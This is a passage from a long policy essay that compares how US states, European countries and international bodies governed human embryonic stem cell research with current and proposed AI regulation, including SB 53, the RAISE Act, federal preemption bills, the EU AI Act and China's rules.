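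In *Human embryonic stem cell research and Proposition 71*, Burgin (2016) weighed perceived flaws like these against the program's strengths, using interviews from 2008 and 2009 with people in California and on Capitol Hill. She concluded that, given Bush's policy, the country had benefited from the states' experiments.

By 2019 CIRM was running out of its first $3 billion. Obama had ended the Bush policy ten years earlier, so the original reason for the agency was gone. Supporters still asked voters for more money, and in November 2020 Proposition 14 passed by 51 percent to 49, as BioEdge reported in *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine gets a second lease on life*. The measure authorized another $5.5 billion in bonds and set aside $1.5 billion of that for diseases of the brain and nerves. It also expanded the board to 35 members, which was not what the reviewers had wanted.

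CIRM now describes its field as stem cell and gene therapy, and much of its effort goes to clinical trials. It has about 67 staff (CIRM, 2026), and in June its board approved a $662 million research budget for 2026–27. Jensen had earlier estimated that the money would run out in 2031 if CIRM spent $464 million a year, according to BioscienceLA's *Head of CIRM, California's stem cell research funding agency, to leave mid-month*. The larger budget presumably brings that date closer. In September 2025, scientists complained in a letter that the agency was refusing applications without weighing their scientific merit. Several directors listened sympathetically at a meeting in January 2026, according to Jensen's *A California Question* (2026), but the dispute over "good science" and the agency's newer priorities continued.

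The federal funding gap that CIRM was supposed to fill has partly reopened. While NIH's pause on new cell lines lasts, a laboratory that derives one can again seek money from a state agency.

### The other states

New Jersey started before California, with much less money. Two state-by-state surveys by Stateline, the Pew Charitable Trusts' news service, record what governors and legislatures promised: *Embryonic stem cell research divides states* (2007) and *States applaud new stem cell funding* (2009).

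| State | Start | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | January 2004 | $10 million over ten years, later $270 million for buildings |
| California | November 2004 | $3 billion over ten years |
| Connecticut | June 2005 | $100 million over ten years |
| Illinois | July 2005 | $10 million, and $5 million more after Bush's 2006 veto |
| Maryland | 2006 | $15 million, then $23 million for 2008 |
| New York | April 2007 | $600 million over 11 years |
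| Massachusetts | June 2008 | $1 billion for all the life sciences, stem cells included |

Wisconsin, where Thomson worked, planned a $750 million research center with public and private money because its legislature would not appropriate research funds. In November 2007, New Jersey's voters rejected a $450 million bond for research grants, leaving the state with money for stem cell buildings but much less for the scientists who would work in them.

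Supporters of state funding gave three kinds of reasons, usually together. Scientists pointed to research that federal funding did not cover. Douglas Kerr, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, had restored some movement to paralyzed rats with nerve cells grown from mouse embryonic stem cells, and wanted to try human cells in pigs. The federally approved lines did not reliably produce the nerve cells he needed. Maryland's $15 million could have paid for newer lines, but it was a single appropriation, and Kerr told Gross that he did not know how he would keep the animals the following year.

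Daniel Perry, who led a coalition of patient groups and universities, told Russo that after Proposition 71 the debate in the states had shifted from when life begins to economic development. An Illinois legislator who was unsure about embryo research could still worry about losing a biotechnology company to California. Such worries led to efforts to recruit scientists. In 2005 the governor of Illinois, Rod Blagojevich, wrote to leading scientists in Missouri, where legislators were trying to ban the research, and invited them to move. A survey by Aaron Levine, then at Princeton University, suggests that state policies affected where stem cell scientists wanted to work.

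Other states banned the research. The 2007 survey lists six: Arkansas, Indiana, Louisiana, Michigan, North Dakota and South Dakota. Levine (2007), in *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, separates Louisiana, Michigan and South Dakota, which banned all embryo research, from states that banned only the creation of cloned embryos. He also counts several whose older or vaguer laws seemed to hinder the work, for a total of ten restrictive states. Unlike the federal rule, state bans applied regardless of who funded the research. When a woman offered Sean Morrison, a stem cell scientist at the University of Michigan, her leftover embryos for work on Parkinson's disease, he had to suggest a laboratory in another state.

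Voters tended to support the research when it was on the ballot. Missouri voters protected it in the state constitution in 2006, and Michigan voters overturned their state's ban in 2008.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) put state funding for hESC research at $250 million in 2007. Stateline reporter Vestal counted about $230 million in grants by seven states over two years, more than three times the federal amount. The figures differ, probably because one includes commitments and the other only awards, but by either count the states outspent Washington on this research.

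It is less clear that the states filled the gap. The Georgia Institute of Technology's *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010) summarizes a study that found Connecticut put 97 percent of its grants into hESC work and California 75 percent, but New York and New Jersey only 21 percent. Most of the hESC grants could have gone to projects that NIH was allowed to fund. Burrill Report's article on the same study notes that even in California and Connecticut, fewer than a fifth of these grants went to research clearly ineligible for federal money. The researchers guessed that scientists had trouble getting the newer cells or the patent rights, or had moved on to alternatives such as iPSCs. So a state that sets out to replace missing federal support may mostly add to the support that already exists.

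### From state money to state duties

In AI, the gap that states have tried to fill is a legal one, because no federal law is written for frontier developers.

California acted first again. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers that train models above a compute threshold, and the largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. It imposes similar duties from January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill in spring 2026, according to the Future of Privacy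 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

These laws have a lot in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety plans, even as the federal government "actively opposed" state regulation.

Washington had less reason to oppose state stem cell programs than it has to oppose state AI rules. A California grant to Stanford required nothing of people in other states, but a California rule on how AI developers manage risk affects a product used in every state, and companies that dislike the rule can ask Congress to override it. Even so, Congress came close to overriding the states on stem cells when the House voted in 2001 and 2003 to make cloning a human embryo a federal crime, even for research. Either bill would have outlawed some of the work that Proposition 71 was meant to fund, but neither passed the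 Senate.

### The attempts to override

Federal attempts to block state AI laws began in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year halt on state AI regulation inside a budget bill. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money, so the order again put a condition on federal funding, this time for states. The order cannot void a state law itself, since only Congress or a court can do that.

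In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties for frontier developers and overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By then eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, according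 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By the end of the year the leading proposals had dropped the override of state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them in Transformer, a newsletter that openly favors strong rules. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws.

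Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Both bills rely on independent organizations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

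### Can one large state set the terms?

California is now considering rules that go beyond SB 53. A report that Newsom commissioned, published on 18 November 2026, recommended giving the state power to issue emergency shutdown orders and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the states the best bet for quick action and reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations from January. On 7 December legislators introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

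The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), the state's stem cell program, wrote detailed ethical standards, and its officials offered them to other states as a model in Lomax, Hall and Lo's *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (2007). But the standards were binding only for research that CIRM funded, so a scientist in Boston with private support could ignore them.

California has more influence over AI than it had over stem cell research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and no large developer would want to give up the state's customers. A safety plan that a company publishes for Californians is available to everyone. The Supreme Court has also given states some room to regulate products made elsewhere. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were outside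 the state. One large state can therefore probably set disclosure rules for the whole country, unless Congress stops it.

A moratorium on self-improving AI would be harder to extend this way because it would govern a company's internal research, which can take place in a data center in another state. California could threaten to bar the resulting model from its market, but it would first have to learn how the company made it.

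### One federal rule or many

Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national rule on grounds of uniformity, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists among the main reasons for their draft. A model is the same in every state, and fifty sets of duties would cost developers money without making it any safer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte on giving developers "clear rules of the road". Another argument for a single rule is that few states could hire people able to evaluate a frontier model.

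Stem cell scientists made similar complaints about their own patchwork of state rules. Carl Gulbrandsen, who ran the institute that distributed Thomson's cells, told Russo that it would discourage scientists from moving and working together. William Brody, the president of Johns Hopkins, doubted that smaller states could review grants rigorously. Greely noted that a Californian collaborating abroad might have to satisfy federal law, state law, national guidelines and the university all at once.

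Critics of an override reply that a weak federal rule could leave people with less protection than they have now. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". He added that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and the count of eleven bills and no floor votes supports him.

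The stem cell record also supports leaving states free to act. The patchwork of state policies was a nuisance, and scientists would have preferred generous federal funding, but a uniform national rule between 2001 and 2009 would have been Bush's rule or something stricter. People who now want a uniform rule for AI also cannot know which one they will get. A federal minimum that states may exceed would avoid much of that risk, and it would cost companies little as long as state laws require roughly the same disclosures. The case for overriding state laws would grow stronger if states began giving developers incompatible orders about how to build their models, and California's moratorium could be the first real test.

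If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. Unless Congress overrode them, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force during those 18 months.

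## Why did countries write such different rules, and could the differences last?

Congress could end a disagreement between California and Washington over AI by overriding the states, but nobody has that power over countries, and their rules on embryo research differed widely. In 2005 a scientist in Newcastle could clone a human embryo under a government licence, while one in Bonn risked three years in prison for deriving a cell line from an embryo that a clinic was about to discard.

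### Five sets of rules

The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws* (2012) covers 22 countries outside the United States. Five of them span most of the range of policies, and the table gives their rules around 2005.

| Country | What scientists could do | Who decided | Longest prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Derive lines from leftover, purpose-made or cloned embryos | A standing regulator, project by project | Two years for unlicensed research, ten for cloning a baby |
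| Germany | Import lines derived before 1 January 2002 | Officials, advised by nine experts on an ethics commission | Three years for misusing an embryo or importing cells without approval |
| Italy | Work on imported lines only | Parliament, in the law itself | Six years for experiments on embryos, 20 for cloning a baby |
| Singapore | Derive lines from leftover embryos and, case by case, cloned ones | An advisory committee whose guidelines scientists followed | Ten years for cloning a baby |
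| South Korea | Derive lines from leftover embryos, and from cloned ones to study incurable diseases | The health ministry, with a national bioethics committee | Ten years for cloning a baby |

Italy's parliament left officials almost no discretion. Law 40, in force from March 2004, banned research on embryos and also regulated fertility clinics, which no national law had covered before. Clinics could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to implant all of them, so in principle none would be left over for scientists to request. Opponents forced a referendum in June 2005, but the Catholic bishops urged people to stay at home, and only about a quarter of voters turned out, too few for a valid result, which needed half. The law did not cover imported cell lines, so Italian laboratories could still use them.

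Singapore's government wanted a stem cell industry and planned to spend $300 million on Biopolis, a science park for the technology. Meanwhile, its Bioethics Advisory Committee worked out what scientists should be allowed to do. In 2002 the committee advised them to use existing stem cell lines wherever possible but accepted the derivation of new ones. Scientists followed this advice although no statute required them to.

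South Korea tied its prestige to one scientist, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University, who reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had cloned human embryos and derived stem cells from them. The government gave him money and honors, and the country's first bioethics law took effect in January 2005, when enthusiasm for his work was at its height. But Hwang had fabricated the results and had pressed women who worked for him to donate eggs. The government that should have supervised him was also his main sponsor, which probably made officials slow to ask questions. A new act in 2008 gave egg donors more protection but still allowed cloning for research on incurable diseases.

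### How Britain built a regulator

Britain permitted the most of the five and also checked every project. Its system goes back to 1978, when Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born. Doctors could now create embryos outside the body, and no law covered them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It concluded in 1984 that an early embryo has a special status but does not warrant the protection due to a developed person, so it recommended letting scientists study embryos under licence, up to 14 days after fertilization. Three of the 16 members opposed all embryo research and another four opposed creating embryos for it, so the committee supported creating them by nine to seven, according to a 2002 briefing from the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology.

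Politicians then argued for most of a decade, because the debate over embryos revived the older one over abortion. The government published its plan for a law in 1987, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. According to *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff at fertility clinics, the promise of a regulator was crucial to the Act's passage because the regulator would hold scientists publicly accountable. Members who were uneasy about embryo research could vote for the Act knowing that the research would be supervised.

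The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) started work in 1991, the first body of its kind in the world. Scientists apply to it for a licence for each project, and a licence can last up to three years. According to the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report*, from 2007, the authority's licence committee and outside reviewers check that the research serves a purpose named in the Act, needs human embryos, and needs the number and type requested. The test has since come to include whether existing cell lines or animals would do instead, according to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*. Between August 1991 and March 1999, fertility patients donated 53,497 leftover embryos to research, and scientists created only 118 for the purpose. Whether to allow scientists to create embryos for research, which had split Warnock's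 committee nine to seven, therefore mattered little in practice.

The Act listed five purposes, all concerned with reproduction, such as treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. Deriving stem cells to treat Parkinson's disease fitted none of them. But Parliament had let ministers add purposes by a short order if both houses approved it. An expert group under the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, recommended the change in 2000. The Commons approved it that December by 366 votes to 174, according to New Humanist's *Parliamentary column*. The Lords followed in January, on condition that one of their own committees study the subject. Their majority was 120, according to The Scientist's *Therapeutic cloning of human embryos to go ahead*. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* let the HFEA license research that increases knowledge of embryo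 development or serious disease, or that helps apply this knowledge to treatments. Britain had settled the matter a little over two years after Thomson's paper, without reopening the 1990 Act.

The old Act defined an embryo by fertilization, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court agreed with the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. That seemed to leave no British law against cloning a baby. Parliament passed a ban within three weeks, and the Appeal Court reversed the ruling in January 2002.

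Anne McLaren, a Cambridge biologist, told the Commons committee that the system had worked for 16 years with few major problems. She had sat on Warnock's committee, so she was partly judging her own work. The Lords' committee also found in 2002 that the HFEA was highly regarded, except among people who opposed the Act in principle. A regulator could not win those people over, but the HFEA gave the majority enough confidence to keep permitting the research.

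### Why the rules differed

Public opinion explains little of the difference. In a survey around the start of 2001, considerable majorities in the United States, France, Germany and Britain worried that science might transform nature too much, but equally large majorities would have allowed scientists to clone human cells to make organs for transplant. Thomas Banchoff, who mentions these results in *Path Dependence and Value-Driven Issues* (Banchoff, 2005), argues that politicians in Britain and Germany appealed to the same two values, protecting human life and helping the sick. He attributes the difference to the laws and institutions each country already had when the stem cell debate began. Political scientists call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder.

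Germany made its early choice after its first IVF birth, in 1982. The government appointed a group led by Ernst Benda, a former head of the Constitutional Court. In 1985 the group called for criminal penalties for creating embryos for research but, like Warnock's committee, would have allowed some experiments on embryos left over from IVF. The German parliament, the Bundestag, refused to allow even those experiments. The Embryo Protection Law, in force from 1991, made it a crime to use an embryo for anything except its own survival.

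Banchoff (2008), in *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States*, gives several reasons for Germany's strict rules. Germany's constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, in response to the crimes of Nazism. The Constitutional Court cited that principle in 1975 when it struck down a law allowing abortion on demand in the first three months. In 1989 the Catholic and Lutheran churches jointly declared their opposition to embryo research. In the United States the churches' main opponents on this issue were on the secular left, but in Germany the Greens and many Social Democrats sided with the churches because they remembered Nazi eugenics and distrusted anyone who sorted human lives by usefulness.

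Expert commissions mattered less than one might expect. Warnock's committee, Benda's group and the American panels of 1979 and 1994 would all have permitted some research on leftover embryos, but only Britain set up an institution based on that advice. By the time scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, that institution already had staff, expertise and a reputation.

The Embryo Protection Law did not mention cells derived abroad, and in 2001 German scientists applied for public money to import some. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to allow it. A parliamentary commission was already considering the question, so he appointed an ethics council with more liberal members, and the two bodies reached opposite conclusions. In January 2002 the Bundestag voted 340 to 265 for a compromise close to Bush's. Scientists could import lines derived before 2002 if they had important research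 aims that no other method could serve.

Bush never moved his cutoff date, but the Bundestag moved Germany's once, in April 2008, after scientists complained that the old stem cell lines were few and of poor quality. It chose 1 May 2007, almost a year in the past, so nobody could rush to meet it. The research minister, Annette Schavan, promised there would be no second change, but the next generation of scientists had reason to hope for one.

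*Diverging against all odds* (Engeli and Rothmayr Allison, 2013) tested path dependence across Western Europe. Countries had not drifted toward permissive rules, as they should have if money and scientific ambition decided policy. The strongest factor was a country's earlier policy on assisted reproduction. Italy fits this theory poorly, since it had no IVF law and wrote its rules on IVF and stem cell research at the same time. Banchoff's comparison, which he extended to France in *Embryo Politics* (Banchoff, 2011), does not cover Asia. Singapore and South Korea better fit an explanation in Brian Salter's *Transnational governance and cultural politics*, in which governments compete for a place in a future stem cell market.

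### Treaties and shared budgets

All five countries in the table made it a crime to clone a baby, and hardly any government defended the idea at the United Nations, but governments still could not agree on a treaty against it. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty banning only reproductive cloning and leaving research cloning to each country, although both opposed research cloning at home. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning both. They argued that a partial ban would tacitly approve of creating embryos in order to destroy them, and that once cloned embryos existed, nobody could reliably prevent them from being implanted. Britain and other countries that wanted the research would not sign a treaty that banned both. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later governments gave up on a binding agreement.

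On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked members to ban human cloning so far as it was "incompatible with human dignity", and each government could decide which forms were. The declaration obliged no country to change its law, and the UN's own press release includes a description of it as "a weak, non-binding political statement". The binding rules against cloning babies were national laws, which several governments had already passed without a treaty.

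Inside the European Union, members could not ignore each other's laws as easily, because they paid for research together. A German taxpayer could end up financing an experiment in Sweden that would be a crime in Germany. Salter reproduces a European Commission survey of the 15 members as of March 2003. Five had laws that allowed scientists to derive stem cells from leftover embryos, and only Britain among them also allowed scientists to create embryos for that purpose. Six prohibited deriving the cells, but three of those let scientists import them. Four had no specific law.

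The quarrel began over the EU research budget for 2002 to 2006. Austria, Germany, Ireland and Italy won a moratorium on funding embryo research until the end of 2003, with an exception for existing cell lines. The Commission then proposed funding the derivation of new cell lines only from leftover embryos created before 27 June 2002, a cutoff date like the American and German ones. The European Parliament removed the date, and the member governments rejected the Parliament's version. The moratorium expired without agreement, so work on leftover embryos became eligible for funding by default.

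The same fight resumed over the next budget. Pincock, in *EU won't stop funding stem cell research* (2006), reported that eight countries led by Germany wanted no money for human embryonic stem cells, while Britain and France wanted funding for every stage. Ministers reached a compromise on 24 July 2006. They spent most of that day on the issue, though this research had received about 0.4 percent of the EU's health research money. The EU would fund no project that destroyed embryos, but this would "not prevent Community funding of subsequent steps", according to CORDIS's *Stem cell compromise allows approval of FP7 by Council*. Harriet Rabb's distinction between deriving cells and using them had become European policy. Germany and Italy accepted the compromise. Austria, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Slovakia voted against, but could not block the budget without Germany and Italy.

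The compromise let governments with incompatible laws share a budget, but few people found it logical. The British geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge called it "rather irrational" to fund research on the cells but not their derivation. The EU's ethics advisers had earlier seen a "double morality" in countries that forbade derivation but imported the cells.

European courts have imposed a common rule in one case and allowed national differences in another. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice barred patents in all member states on nerve cells whose production had required destroying embryos. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Italy's refusal to let a woman donate her embryos to research, partly because European countries had reached no consensus on the question. *Mending the Gaps* (2022), a review of 46 European countries, still describes the continent's stem cell policies as varied.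 The differences have lasted for more than two decades, with minor changes.

### Three approaches to AI

The EU's 27 members have given up much of the freedom on AI that they kept on embryos, because the AI Act of 2024 applies to all of them. The EU has broad power to make common rules for products sold in its market, including AI systems, but much less power over moral questions. Salter writes that when the European Parliament tried to add bans on using cloned embryos to a law on the safety of human tissue, the Commission replied that the treaty allowed the EU to protect public health there but not to pursue "ethical objectives".

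The AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine such a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The compute threshold could become outdated, as Britain's definition of an embryo did, if developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

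An amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and that ban began to apply this month. The EU delayed its broad, expensive duties and quickly banned something almost nobody defends in public, much as governments did with cloning babies.

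China has regulated AI piece by piece. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for its output, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Research not offered to the public is exempt. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. In October the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. These would restrict technology leaving the country, unlike Germany's stem cell controls, which applied to imports.

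The United States has state AI laws and three competing federal proposals that have not been enacted. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation", though he also wanted AI's bad elements managed carefully.

Path dependence probably explains much of this divergence too. The EU adapted its system for certifying products, and China extended the controls it already had over online information. American technology companies had developed under few federal rules, and Congress has not yet agreed to change that. If the stem cell pattern holds, governments will adjust dates and definitions but keep the basic form of each system.

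### Which harms cross a border?

One objection to expecting such stability with AI is that its harms can cross borders. Countries could live with each other's stem cell laws because an embryo destroyed in Newcastle injured nobody in Munich. But an AI system developed under lax rules in one country might help someone attack hospitals in another, whose stricter law would not have protected anyone.

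The claim about stem cells is only partly right. For people who believed that an embryo is a human being, national borders made no moral difference, and until 2008 Germany could prosecute its own scientists for some stem cell work abroad. But foreign research didn't endanger the countries that objected to it, as Poland might object to British research, and no government thought the issue worth a trade war. Companies also had little reason to demand uniform rules. Salter reports that only ten American firms were active in the field in 2003, spending a combined $70 million. Different stem cell laws could therefore coexist for at least two reasons. The second, weak commercial pressure, is missing for AI, because its developers sell worldwide and would much prefer one set of rules.

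But many AI harms are local. A hiring program that rejects older applicants hurts people in the country where the employer uses it, and that country's regulators can fine the employer. The same is true of a driverless car that hits a pedestrian or a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. Such harms have already happened, and countries can keep different rules for them indefinitely, as they do with speed limits. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer trained them.

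Downloadable models weaken this reply. Someone outside the EU can download a model, strip out its safeguards and make fake nude images of a person in Lisbon. European authorities can order websites to remove the images but may never reach the person who made them. German officials had an easier task with stem cells because the cells arrived in a flask addressed to a known laboratory. Its scientists had usually applied for permission and would publish their results.

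Local rules give the least protection against the worst harms people fear, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that its own developer cannot control. A country could still prepare, for example by making laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, but its safety would depend on the least careful country able to build such a system. These harms are speculative, so the case for common rules against them rests on forecasts, unlike the case for local rules on hiring software. Common rules would not need the agreement of every United Nations member, at least at first, because only a few countries have the companies and data centers to train frontier models, whereas any country with a fertility clinic and a good biology department could derive stem cells.

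The failed cloning treaty suggests that those few should agree on one narrow thing and leave their other disputes out of it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, and neither government seems to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Hardly any government had ever wanted to clone a baby, but both countries want frontier models, so a limit on training them would be much harder to agree on.

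## Can a limit be set before anyone can cross it?

The bans on cloning babies restricted nothing scientists could do, because none could clone one. The 14-day rule, which stops scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks, also restricted nothing they could do at first. Mary Warnock's committee proposed it in 1984, when embryos survived in a dish for only a few days, and no laboratory came near the limit until 2016. Legislators and AI developers are now trying to set similar limits before the capabilities they fear exist. Some of those limits ran into problems within a year or two.

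### Why fourteen days

About two weeks after fertilization, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears on the embryo and fixes where its head and tail will be. Until then the embryo can still split into identical twins, and most of its cells will form the placenta and membranes rather than the body. The Warnock Committee treated the streak as the start of an individual's development. Nerve cells come later still, so an embryo within the 14-day limit could not feel anything. The argument did not persuade people who believed that life begins at fertilization, since an embryo that can still become twins is already alive.

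Warnock also wanted a rule that inspectors could check. They could check a limit in days from dated records, without somebody having to examine every embryo for the streak. She conceded that the number was partly arbitrary but defended it because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. Britain's 1990 Act uses both tests. According to the regulator, the HFEA, research must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

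The 14-day limit spread widely. *Modeling policy development*, by Fabbri, Ginoza and colleagues, compared 11 countries that do a lot of this research and found the limit in ten of them. The eleventh, Germany, forbids embryo research altogether. In the United States the limit appears only in professional guidelines, and France did not write it into law until 2021.

One reason the 14-day rule spread so easily is that it didn't stop scientists from doing anything they were able to do. For Warnock's committee, growing embryos past 14 days was "a purely imaginary notion", according to the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suspects that the rule was never a moral constraint, only a signal to the public that some things are off limits (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*). She is probably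 right about the early decades, although the signal, like the promise of a regulator, probably reassured uneasy members of Parliament. Nobody could tell whether the limit would restrain scientists until they were able to break it.

### Two laboratories reach the line

In May 2016 Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group at the University of Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou's at the Rockefeller University in New York reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They had found a culture medium and a surface that let embryos attach to the dish roughly as they would to a womb. The embryos kept organizing themselves without signals from a mother. Both groups ended their experiments to stay within the limit.

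The New York group's decision to stop is more informative because no federal law required it. But the group gave up little by stopping, since it already had a landmark result and nobody knew how much longer the embryos would have lived. The technique has improved since then, and a briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, reports that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it.

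Calls to move the limit began almost at once. Simon Fishel, an IVF specialist, told reporters that a 28-day limit would bring enormous medical benefits, according to BioEdge, while Zernicka-Goetz wanted no change without agreement among the public, ethicists and scientists. Supporters chose 28 days because scientists have almost no way to observe the third and fourth weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects start, but can study later stages in tissue from terminated pregnancies.

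On 26 May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) removed growing embryos past 14 days from the list of prohibited experiments in its guidelines. Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) notes that the society did not replace the limit with a longer one. It recommended public discussion in each country and, where the public broadly supported longer experiments and the law allowed them, a review of each proposal. French legislators, who were revising their own law at the time, chose a fixed limit instead. The Senate had approved 21 days in 2020, but the National Assembly insisted on 14.

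Official advisers have since recommended extending the limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and the HFEA did the same in 2024 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) finished a review begun in early 2025 and recommended 30 days. That would let researchers observe the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the start of organ formation. Anyone working past 14 days would have to justify a time limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. The legal limit is still 14 days because Parliament would have to amend the Act to change it.

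Smajdor objects that scientists accepted the limit while it did not hinder them and asked for a longer one as soon as it did. She says the public in the review was moved by benefits that scientists had described, and that scientists stand to gain most from the change. Norah Fogarty of King's College London replies in the same collection that the council deliberately consulted underrepresented groups and people with experience of the treatments. She thinks the question is an ethical one for society to settle.

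A limit is still worth having if it lasts 36 years and changes only after a public review. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, credits the rule's clarity and stability with winning public trust. But the proposed 30-day limit is justified mainly by what scientists could learn by then, whereas the 14-day limit was based on a claim about when an individual begins.

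### Rules that scientists wrote for themselves

The limit that Brivanlou's group followed came from the National Academies, the private bodies that advise the American government on science. Bush's 2001 funding policy specified which cell lines NIH grantees could use, but the federal government had not told privately funded laboratories how to treat embryos or their donors. In April 2005 the Academies published guidelines to fill the gap.

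The guidelines called for each university to set up an oversight committee of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public. A laboratory had to get the committee's approval before deriving a new line or putting hESCs into animals. The guidelines ruled out paying couples for embryos, growing embryos past 14 days or the primitive streak, and breeding animals that might carry human eggs or sperm. The ISSCR followed with international guidelines in 2006 and has revised them several times.

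Nobody could prosecute a university for ignoring the Academies' guidelines, but the major American stem cell institutions adopted them. Their lawyers were already nervous about federal grants, and a scandal over embryos could have led Congress to punish the whole institution. A published standard also gave a university a defense if a newspaper or donor complained. Funders and journals then made the guidelines harder to avoid. California's stem cell agency, CIRM, required similar oversight as a condition of its money, and journals expect authors to state how they handled the ethics. Fabbri and colleagues found that papers on embryo models claim compliance with the ISSCR's guidelines or borrow their wording. A scientist who broke the rules would have had trouble getting funded, published or hired.

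J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, thinks this arrangement makes the debate less democratic. In *Experiments in Democracy* (2017), his history of the American embryo debates, he argues that expert bodies decided which questions and words were reasonable, and only then invited the public to take part. For example, some scientists and ethics committees called the embryo of the first 14 days a "pre-embryo". The word sounded like biology, but anyone who accepted it had already conceded much of the moral argument.

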